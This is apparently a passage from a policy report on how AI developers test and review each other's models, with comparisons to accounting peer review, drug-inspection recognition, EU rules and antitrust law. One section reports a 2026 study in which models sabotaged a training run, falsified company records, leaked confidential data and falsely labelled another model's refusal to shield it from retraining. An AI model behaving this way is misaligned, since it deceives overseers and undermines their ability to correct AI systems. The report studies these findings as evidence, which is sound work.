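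A developer may already have trained its own models to fix the problems its tests revealed, which would have the opposite effect. Neither company claimed to have balanced these effects. Both said they were not aiming for exact comparisons, and Anthropic said it was looking for broad impressions of which behaviours were present.

Hiding the model's name from the Claude judge removes only one possible source of favouritism. The judge might still recognise or prefer a familiar writing style, and people still chose which behaviours to score, which examples to print and which findings to put in the summary. Those choices give people much more opportunity to be gentle with the other lab than the scoring of a single conversation does.

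### Testing rivals without an agreement

A developer with an account can test another developer's publicly sold model without permission. Comparing such tests with the 2025 exercise might show whether an agreement between developers makes reviewers gentler. The best candidate is *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on its research blog on 13 July 2026. The study examined 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and it mentions no agreement with the other five developers. One co-author works at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the lead author did the work through an Anthropic fellowship.

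The researchers looked for ways AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision) might do harm in simulated workplaces. When they found a revealing scenario, they ran it 20 times on each of about a dozen models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 classified the outcomes, so a competitor's model judged Claude. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to label another model's behaviour, with 90 attempts per model.

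| Behaviour in the simulation | High rates | Low rates |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly interfering with an AI training run | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 | Ten models, none in 200 runs |
| Altering company records to hide a suspicious payment | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20; Grok 4.3, 19 of 20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 | Six models, none |
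| Giving another model's behaviour a false label | Claude Mythos Preview, 86%; Claude Opus 4.7, 83% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% |

The labelling experiment was the most damaging for Anthropic. The researchers showed each model a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed its instructions. They told the models that a truthful "no" would help train future models not to refuse. Claude models often falsely answered "yes". When the researchers said instead that a "yes" would be used to train against refusal, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. This kind of result is also a reason for caution about the use of Claude as a judge in 2025, although that judge had a different task.

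Anthropic was therefore willing to publish harsh results about its rivals and itself without being invited to. It published the Gemini finding even though Google is one of its largest investors and suppliers, so that dependence does not always keep Anthropic quiet. But this is a single case, and we can't tell from it whether Anthropic has held back other findings about Google.

The study is much weaker evidence about which company's models are safest. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were working with. They refined the training-run scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini's high rate may partly reflect that tuning. But Opus 4.5 never interfered secretly, which suggests tuning isn't the whole explanation. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By the statistical method the researchers use for their error bars,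 a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

Comparing the two exercises can't measure leniency either. The 2026 study used newer models, different scenarios and a different judge, and it was designed to find dramatic failures in agents. Any of these differences could account for a harsher tone than the 2025 report's. To isolate the effect of an agreement, the same team would have to run the same tests on comparable models, with an agreement covering only some of them. No developer has published anything like that.

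Retaliation is also a risk when a company tests a competitor's model without an agreement. OpenAI and Google can test Claude whenever they like, so Anthropic still has to consider what they might publish in response. An uninvited reviewer doesn't have to negotiate scope or exchange results on a schedule, but it loses the help that a willing developer can provide, such as relaxing filters and warning the reviewer when the test setup is broken.

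A rival can also cut off access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025, the same month the joint results appeared. Anthropic alleged that OpenAI programmers had broken its terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. The dispute was about commercial use, not safety testing, but a company that depends on a competitor's API for its tests could lose access in a similar dispute.

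### Attempts at a second round

Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, helped arrange the 2025 exercise and wanted it to become normal practice. According to OODA Loop, he argued that such collaboration mattered more now that AI had entered a "consequential" stage of development. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers involved, also wanted more joint testing, and both men hoped other developers would join.

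Anthropic was less enthusiastic about joint exercises in its own report. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of the company's safety testing, because these take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought it would be easier to spread good tests by publishing them for any developer or outside evaluator to use. Anthropic has released several of its tools this way. Developers can use a published test without an agreement with their rivals, but they can also train their models to pass it.

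No second exchange of results appears to have become public, though the two companies discussed one in 2026. The Information reported the talks that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 summarized the main terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

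Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as ongoing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had quietly dropped the deal after reaching the contract stage. The Information's headline is consistent with both accounts.

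The proposed terms would have improved on the 2025 exercise mainly by making the commitment binding. They would still have limited reviewers to commercial models, the largest gap in the 2025 exercise, so reviewers would have found flaws only after customers had access to the models. A ban on keeping data could also make the results harder to check, because nobody could return to deleted transcripts to see whether a reviewer had understated a failure. It is unclear from the public summaries whether the companies planned an exception.

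There also appears to be no public example of one frontier developer reviewing another's full safety case. The 2025 exercise was much narrower. Anthropic found that GPT-4.1 would help with dangerous requests, but acknowledged that it had not tested whether OpenAI's external filters would have blocked them in practice. Someone reviewing a safety case would have had to examine those filters, OpenAI's evidence that they worked, and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators have done some work of this kind, but neither company asked the other to do it.

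## How one developer's results come to be accepted by others

Once a developer has tested a rival's model, everyone else can either repeat the tests or rely on the results. Industries that trade across borders often accept existing results, because repeating every test in every country is slow and expensive. AI developers have no formal system for accepting each other's results, but parts of one exist in European rules and in the developers' own safety policies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that could add more parts.

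### How formal recognition works

Laboratory testing has perhaps the most complete system. If a laboratory in Brazil measures the pesticide in a shipment of coffee, a buyer in Germany can't easily judge whether the laboratory is any good. In 2000, members of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) signed an arrangement that deals with this in five steps:

1. Laboratories work to a common standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff competence, equipment, methods, impartiality and the reporting of uncertainty.
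2. A national accreditation body inspects each laboratory and accredits it for particular tests.
3. Evaluators from other countries' accreditation bodies examine that body, partly by watching it assess laboratories, and return every few years.
4. Accreditation bodies that pass treat each other's accredited results as equivalent to their own, and encourage regulators and buyers to do the same.
5. If an accreditation body's work deteriorates, the others can suspend or expel it. It can likewise suspend a laboratory.

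An organiser may also send the same sample to many laboratories and compare their results. This tends to reveal which laboratories measure poorly, even if their paperwork is excellent.

The third step is a kind of reciprocal review, so it has the usual weakness that reviewers may be lenient with those who will later review them. Denmark's accreditation body, for example, may hesitate to fail the Dutch one if Dutch evaluators will review it next year. EU law gives each member state a single non-profit accreditation body and forbids these bodies to compete with each other, which removes one possible source of bias. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so reviews among them would lack this protection.

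The United States and the European Union needed about two decades to accept each other's inspections of drug factories. They first agreed to this in 1998, but never finished deciding whether their inspectorates were equivalent. A new agreement took effect in November 2017, after the EU had assessed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the FDA had approved eight of the EU's 28 national inspectorates. The FDA finished assessing the others, each separately, in July 2019.

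The agreement covered only factory inspections, so passing one did not make a drug legal to sell on the other side of the Atlantic. At first, it left out vaccines and products made from blood plasma. Either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory if it has doubts. The agreement also lets the FDA send more of its inspectors to countries whose authorities it trusts less.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case of regulators relying on another regulator's faulty assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, after Boeing employees had done much of the checking on its behalf. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, approved it the same month. EASA had examined selected parts of the design and otherwise relied on the FAA, as an agreement between them allowed. Many other regulators also relied on the FAA's certificate.

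Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents. The dozens of national approvals therefore gave passengers much less assurance than one would expect from so many.

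Recognition broke down within days of the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day and EASA the day after that, both before the FAA did. EASA then insisted on reviewing the redesign itself and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about two months after the FAA.

### How a mistake spreads

Suppose that a reviewer misses a serious flaw with probability 0.2. If three reviewers work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or once in 125 flawed models. If one reviewer does the work and the other two accept its result, all three miss it with probability 0.2, or once in five, even though a model that passes has three approvals in both cases.

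Suppose that half the time the three reviewers share a blind spot, so they all catch the flaw or all miss it, and the rest of the time their mistakes are independent. All three then miss the flaw with probability (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.008) = 0.104.

| Separate reviews | All miss it, unrelated mistakes | All miss it, blind spot shared half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two | 0.04 | 0.12 |
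| Three | 0.008 | 0.104 |

Recognition saves money and time, which may be worth some extra risk. Suppose that each review costs $2 million and that 5% of models have a serious flaw (both figures are invented). If reviewers share blind spots half the time, a second review catches an extra flaw in 0.4% of models, at a cost of $500 million per flaw caught. A third review catches one in another 0.08%, at $2.5 billion each. The second review is worth paying for if an undetected flaw would do more than $500 million of damage, and the third if it would do more than $2.5 billion.

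The companies could also spend the savings on a better first review. If spending $6 million reduced one team's miss rate to 0.1, that team would do slightly better than the three reviewers with shared blind spots. A single review would also be easier to schedule, because three six-week reviews take 18 weeks in sequence, and running them at the same time requires the developer's staff to help three teams at once.

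The effort saved by accepting a single result doesn't seem worth the risk when a model could do catastrophic damage. Accepting one makes more sense for a small update to a model that two teams have already examined, provided the update really is small.

### Reliance under the EU Code of Practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has rules for deciding when a model is close enough to an earlier one. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. With two exceptions, signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators to test their most capable models for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

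One exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have gone on the market before the Code appeared or have completed the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must also have enough information about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. It can then skip outside evaluation of the new model for that risk if three conditions hold:

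- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- There is no known difference between the models that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

The Code presumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, so the exception mainly helps with successive versions of a company's own models. But the conditions don't require the reference model to be the developer's own. If OpenAI learned enough about a Claude model while reviewing it, OpenAI might be able to use Claude as the reference for its own model and avoid an outside evaluation. Any mistake in Anthropic's risk assessment would then carry over to the assessment of OpenAI's model. The API access the two companies gave each other in 2025 would probably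 not have been enough for OpenAI to do this.

The conditions are also easier to meet for a developer that hasn't looked hard for differences between its model and the reference model. Quick benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, and two models with the same scores may differ in how often they deceive people. The third condition covers this difference only if someone knows about it. The Code does provide for a safety margin, and a developer whose reference model turns out to be unsafe has to find another reference or do the full assessment.

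The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while there are so few good evaluators, but the developer decides what access and terms to offer, and if these are bad enough, nobody qualified may apply.

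### Judging risk against a competitor's

A developer can also rely on a rival's decisions without any agreement, by using the rival's model as a baseline for its own risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen developers that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 included some form of this approach.

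| Developer | How competitors' models entered its framework in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | It might adjust its safeguards if a rival's highly capable model lacked comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security |
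| Meta | A model counted as critical only if the harm could not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to other available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| Amazon | It asked whether a model gave material help beyond existing tools, which may include other models |

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The versions in the table also differed in strength. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment, to remain more protective than the other developer and to share information supporting its decision. Anthropic said it would also press for US regulation. Meta's version was much vaguer, and Williams and colleagues couldn't tell how the company applied it.

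If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, a developer that keeps a strict safeguard on its own model may lose money and customers without making anyone safer. Williams and colleagues accept that this can be true but think a developer would struggle to establish it. The developer would have to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

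All three are hard. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them, so judging another developer's model is likely to be even harder. Rivals may keep their safeguards secret, and some safeguards can't be detected from the model's behavior. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic would have been a poor guide to either company's safeguards, because the relaxed filters would have made them look weaker than the ones customers encountered.

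The total risk may also rise even if the developer is right about its rival. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous health advice once in a million conversations with a safeguard and once in 100,000 without it. Two companies each handle ten million conversations a day. When the first drops the safeguard, its dangerous answers rise from 10 to 100 a day. If the second then does the same because its rival already has, the combined total rises from 110 to 200. The developer's reasoning works better for deliberate misuse, where a criminal may need only one model with weak safeguards. However, Williams and colleagues point out that people can do more harm by combining two models with different strengths.

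They also worry that safeguards could erode over time. One reckless developer could trigger several others to lower their safeguards at once, or each developer could accept a small increase in risk that nobody notices. If developers take turns accepting 5% more risk than the last release, ten such steps raise the risk by about 63%, though no company has accepted more than a 5% increase at any step. The Frontier Model Forum has called this "risk creep".

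Other industries rarely allow this argument. European transport regulators do sometimes compare systems, requiring a new one to be at least as safe as existing ones. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The EU Code allows a similar argument for security, exempting a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than one the public can already download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers could use the same argument for other safety measures.

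These clauses also give a peer reviewer a new reason to be harsh. A developer that reports weak safeguards at a rival may gain grounds for weakening its own. Anyone who accepts a peer review as evidence should therefore check whether the reviewer has since changed its own safeguards because of that review.

### Joint testing by governments

Government institutes don't sell competing models, and they have worked together more closely than the companies have. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They then joined Singapore in running the first exercise of the international network of institutes, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Small differences in method and in how each team set up the model affected the results, so two institutes could honestly report different scores for the same model. They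 would need to agree on methods before either could safely accept the other's scores.

Mutual recognition, which is different from joint testing, would matter most to countries that can't repeat a frontier evaluation. Kenya's institute, for example, helped write tasks in 2025 but apparently ran no models, and would have to rely on someone else's result.

The EU has tried something closer to the third of the five steps. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that a network of evaluators reviewed each other's assessments at a workshop in spring 2025. The European Commission told legislators that the reviews would inform binding rules on how to carry out evaluations under the AI Act. It planned no more workshops. One advantage over review between developers is that the reviewers have no models of their own to protect. But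 each extra reviewer is another organisation that sees confidential material, so developers may be less willing to share it.

Common standards have wider support than common testing. In November 2026, Canada, France and four other countries signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere. The companies promised to follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the declaration.

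### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would cover more of the five steps than anything else now on offer. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). According to The Straits Times, Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

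FINRA, the American regulator for brokers that inspired the plan, is also a privately funded industry body. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it. The three developers wanted federal oversight too, but according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they didn't get it because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said the leading labs would have to set up a body even without government support, according to *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (etnet, 2026).

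李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises reporting by The Information, is the fullest public description of the plan. SAFA would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. These jobs roughly correspond to the common standard and the accreditation of assessors in the laboratory system. The description includes no equivalent of the outside evaluators who check the accreditation body itself. It is also unclear how SAFA would suspend a member or an auditor, and Stan found that its enforcement powers were still undefined.

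The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted others to supplement them. The choice matters for independence. If SAFA only set standards, it would depend on the auditors it certified, and a gap in the standard would affect all of them. With its own testers, it could catch a bad audit, but its funding would come largely from the companies whose models it tested.

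Its leadership is also undecided. For chief executive or chair, the group had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were also on its list. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

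Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as almost anyone, but both would have conflicts of interest to manage. METR might need certification from the body Barnes was advising, and Christiano has a role at one of the founding companies. There is no public answer to the larger question of how members would vote and who could remove the chief executive.

The group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Three closely connected companies would therefore be writing rules that their competitors might eventually have to follow. Cohere's head, Aidan Gomez, has accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He later signed up to common standards in Paris alongside two of those labs, so he may object mainly to who writes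 the rules.

A news aggregator reported that SAFA had formally launched in October 2026, but no reliable public source appears to confirm it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from 2 December, reviews the industry's recent safety initiatives without mentioning SAFA and concludes that there was still "no real enforcement". This is only weak evidence that SAFA had not launched. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for compulsory audits because he thought only a law could make every company comply.

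### What antitrust law allows

Companies that agree on safety standards are still competitors, and section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead applied these rules to the main kinds of safety cooperation:

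| Arrangement | Likely position under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|
| Two developers test each other's models or share incident reports | Unlikely to cause serious trouble; would probably survive the rule of reason |
| They also exchange release dates or pricing plans | Risky, because the exchange could weaken competition |
| One developer pauses on its own | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
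| Developers contract to pause together if one model fails a test | Considerable risk, because courts may see a plain restriction of output |
| A shared auditor's finding about one model obliges the others to pause | Risky, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| Developers pause because a law requires it | No violation |

Peer review therefore carries fairly little antitrust risk. An agreement to accept another company's results would probably be safe too, as long as each company still decided for itself when to release a model. The risk grows when a review by one competitor can delay another's product. Even a company that expects to win a lawsuit may prefer to avoid one, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of scrutiny may have been one reason OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models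 in 2025.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives standards bodies some extra protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and a body that notifies the government in time can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The protection extends to checking whether products meet a standard, but it covers only the standards body, not the companies that take part in it. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus, so SAFA might not qualify if three companies kept control of it.

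Those companies can misuse a standard to exclude a rival. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1988, steel producers recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Court refused to treat this as political lobbying, which antitrust law protects. AI developers could face a similar antitrust risk if they wrote a standard that open models could not meet for reasons unrelated to safety.

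The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one just to talk about safety (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), a request that went far beyond testing each other's models.

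Antitrust enforcers have mostly been sceptical of an exemption for AI safety collaboration. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption seemed to be protecting themselves from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these statements, points to a 2014 policy that reassured companies sharing technical information about cyber-attacks. That policy is a useful precedent for sharing test results, but not necessarily for agreeing on release dates or the pace of development.

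Companies currently have little official guidance on the cases in between. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They later took comments on a replacement until late May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). Until new guidelines appear, developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it explains how it would respond to a planned arrangement. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting.

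## What peer review and paid inspection did in other industries

American accounting firms reviewed each other's work for about 25 years, which gives researchers far more to study than a single exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, no study appears to have directly tested whether professional reviewers go easier on firms that will review them in return. The closest evidence comes from accounting, an experiment with pollution auditors in India, the American nuclear industry and scientific journals.

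### How accounting firms reviewed each other

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's own association, set up the peer review programme in the late 1970s after a series of accounting scandals. It was voluntary at first and became compulsory in the late 1980s for firms that audited listed companies. Each firm had a review every three years and could choose another firm as its reviewer, use a team from a private association of accounting firms, or ask the AICPA to appoint a team. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies, reports that more than 90% chose another firm.

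The AICPA did not let two firms review each other, because it feared collusion. Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of audit files to judge whether the firm's quality controls worked, but they didn't repeat the audits. They also could not examine any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, although those audits were among the most likely to contain serious mistakes.

The best-known review is Deloitte & Touche's clean report on Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited Enron, an energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001 after overstating its earnings. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) dates Deloitte's report to the same month. Deloitte had reviewed 240 of Andersen's audits and made extra checks because of Enron, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. The industry's oversight board sent three or four of its own auditors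 to watch the review.

Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that Deloitte criticised Andersen's record-keeping on some audits, its communication with clients' audit committees and its handling of the letters in which managers vouch for their accounts. Deloitte still passed Andersen overall. Within weeks, Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded Enron documents, and by the end of August 2002 it had stopped auditing listed companies.

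This looks like leniency, but there are other explanations. Deloitte was judging the firm's general controls, and a firm can have decent controls and one disastrous client. Shareholders were already suing over Enron, so the rule about lawsuits probably excluded that audit from the review. Still, Deloitte had good reason to be suspicious, because the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had fined Andersen $7 million only six months earlier over its audits of another client, Waste Management.

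The SEC's staff had also begun a broader study of how the five largest firms reviewed each other. It concluded that final assessments often left out what the staff considered major mistakes, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in CNN/Money's *SEC cut accounting report* (2002). The study "just petered out" after Harvey Pitt became the SEC's chairman in August 2001. Pitt had worked as a lawyer for all five firms and for the AICPA, though there was no specific information that he had cancelled the study. Without the finished study, we can't tell how common or how serious the omissions were.

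### Whether clients learned anything from the opinions

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested whether companies treated peer reviews as informative. They collected the latest reviews of 1,001 accounting firms, dated from 1997 to 2003, and counted how many listed clients each firm gained or lost in the 12 months after its review. They left out Andersen because the Enron scandal was breaking as its review ended.

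| Opinion | Firms | Average net change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: no significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

Two findings by Hilary and Lennox suggest that clients learned something new from the reviews, rather than leaving firms they already knew were bad. There was no significant link between a firm's opinion and its client numbers in the 12 months before the opinion came out. Clients also reacted only to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves.

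However, a review can be informative and still be too favourable. Suppose one accounting firm has eight weaknesses and another has two, and reviewers report only half of what they find (these figures are invented). The published reports list four weaknesses and one, so a client choosing between the firms can still tell which is better. Reports this lenient aren't good enough for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release, because that depends on how many serious flaws the model has, not only on whether a competitor's model has more.

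Reviewers found serious weaknesses at only 4% of the firms. This might mean that most firms were sound or that reviewers were lenient, and Hilary and Lennox acknowledge that reviewers may have missed some serious weaknesses. No reviewed firm disputed its review in its formal reply to the AICPA. This suggests that the criticisms were accurate, but reviewers could still have missed weaknesses, since a firm would be unlikely to complain about an omission.

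The opinions also varied by reviewer. Teams appointed by the AICPA were harsher, although there were only 14 such reviews. Reviewers were harsher on competitors, defined as cases where both firms were national or had offices within 50 miles of each other. Firms that reviewed others received better opinions themselves. They may have been better firms, or their reviewers may have been lenient with fellow reviewers, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

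### Choosing a friendly reviewer

Firms could change reviewers, and Lennox and Pittman found that they were significantly more likely to do so after an opinion that reported serious weaknesses. A reviewer that wanted to keep the work therefore had a reason to be lenient, even though the AICPA had banned reciprocal reviews.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sends its own inspectors to firms that audit listed companies. Its inspections allowed the closest thing to a test of whether peer reviewers were lenient. *Comparing self-regulation and statutory regulation* (Anantharaman, 2012) compared peer opinions with later PCAOB reports on the same firms. Peer opinions tended to be more favourable than PCAOB reports for firms that had chosen their own reviewers and for firms whose reviewers were likely to have had earlier ties to them.

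Reviewers who knew the relevant industry were less likely to give such favourable opinions. Reviewers from the same area as the firm tended to be more negative than the PCAOB was later. Anantharaman's further analysis suggests that these reviewers brought more expertise. Hilary and Lennox attribute a similar result to competition, since nearby firms want the same clients. AI developers know the field and compete with one another, so we should probably expect both effects when they review each other.

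PCAOB reports are an imperfect measure of peer review's accuracy. The inspectors came later, looked at different audits and may have made mistakes, and a firm can get better or worse in the meantime. Anantharaman also found that firms inspected later tended to get better results from the PCAOB than they had from peer review, so the PCAOB's standards may have changed. *Watching the Watchdogs* (2012) compared 106 PCAOB reports on quality controls with 2,355 peer reviews and found that the PCAOB reports listed more deficiencies. But the PCAOB publishes criticism of a firm's controls only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year, so those 106 reports came from unusually bad cases.

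Other studies disagree. Löhlein describes early work by Wallace that found no significant link between the type of reviewer and the result of the review. Lennox and Pittman cite a study of an insurer's private data, which found that firms with worse peer review opinions overworked their staff and accepted riskier clients. They also cite a study that found no link between peer reviews and the quality of clients' reported earnings, but did find one for some PCAOB findings. Overall, the evidence suggests that peer reviewers could often tell good firms from bad ones, and that firms could get a better opinion by choosing the right reviewer.

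Firms could also prepare for the reviewer's visit. In a survey that Löhlein cites, almost half of the firms said they had worked on the selected files before handing them over. A fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewer saw, and most of these firms chose audits that were unlikely to cause trouble. Even a strict and independent reviewer would have judged these firms too favourably.

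### What public inspection changed

The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors and gets its money from fees on listed companies, so a firm can't drop an inspector it dislikes. Under the old system, the AICPA once withdrew funding from the board that oversaw peer review, after a dispute over how much authority it should have. An AI standards body that relied on its members for money would be exposed to similar pressure.

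But the public learned less from PCAOB inspectors than from peer reviewers, even though the inspectors were more independent. Lennox and Pittman found that clients didn't respond to PCAOB reports as they had to peer reviews. They attribute this to the PCAOB's public reports giving no overall rating and usually omitting problems with a firm's quality controls. Some critics also thought the inspectors knew less about current practice than working auditors did.

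The independence also may not last. In 2025 and 2026, the SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) predicts that these changes will make the PCAOB a less assertive inspector. It quotes a large law firm's view that there has "never been a better time" to challenge the PCAOB's findings.

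Like the accounting firms, AI developers choose their reviewers, can drop a harsh one and control much of what a reviewer sees, but they lack some of the protections accounting had. Accountants worked to common standards and used the same few opinions, so a reader could compare one firm with another. The AICPA also banned reciprocal review, while the 2025 exercise had no such ban. Accounting reviewers therefore had less reason to fear retaliation from the firm they were reviewing, so the accounting studies may understate how lenient AI developers would be as reviewers.

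### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives much stronger evidence about who should choose and pay an inspector. Since 1996, the state had required certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half the factories to the new system and left the rest in the old one for two years.

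| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Back-checks during the audits | None | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on the back-checks |

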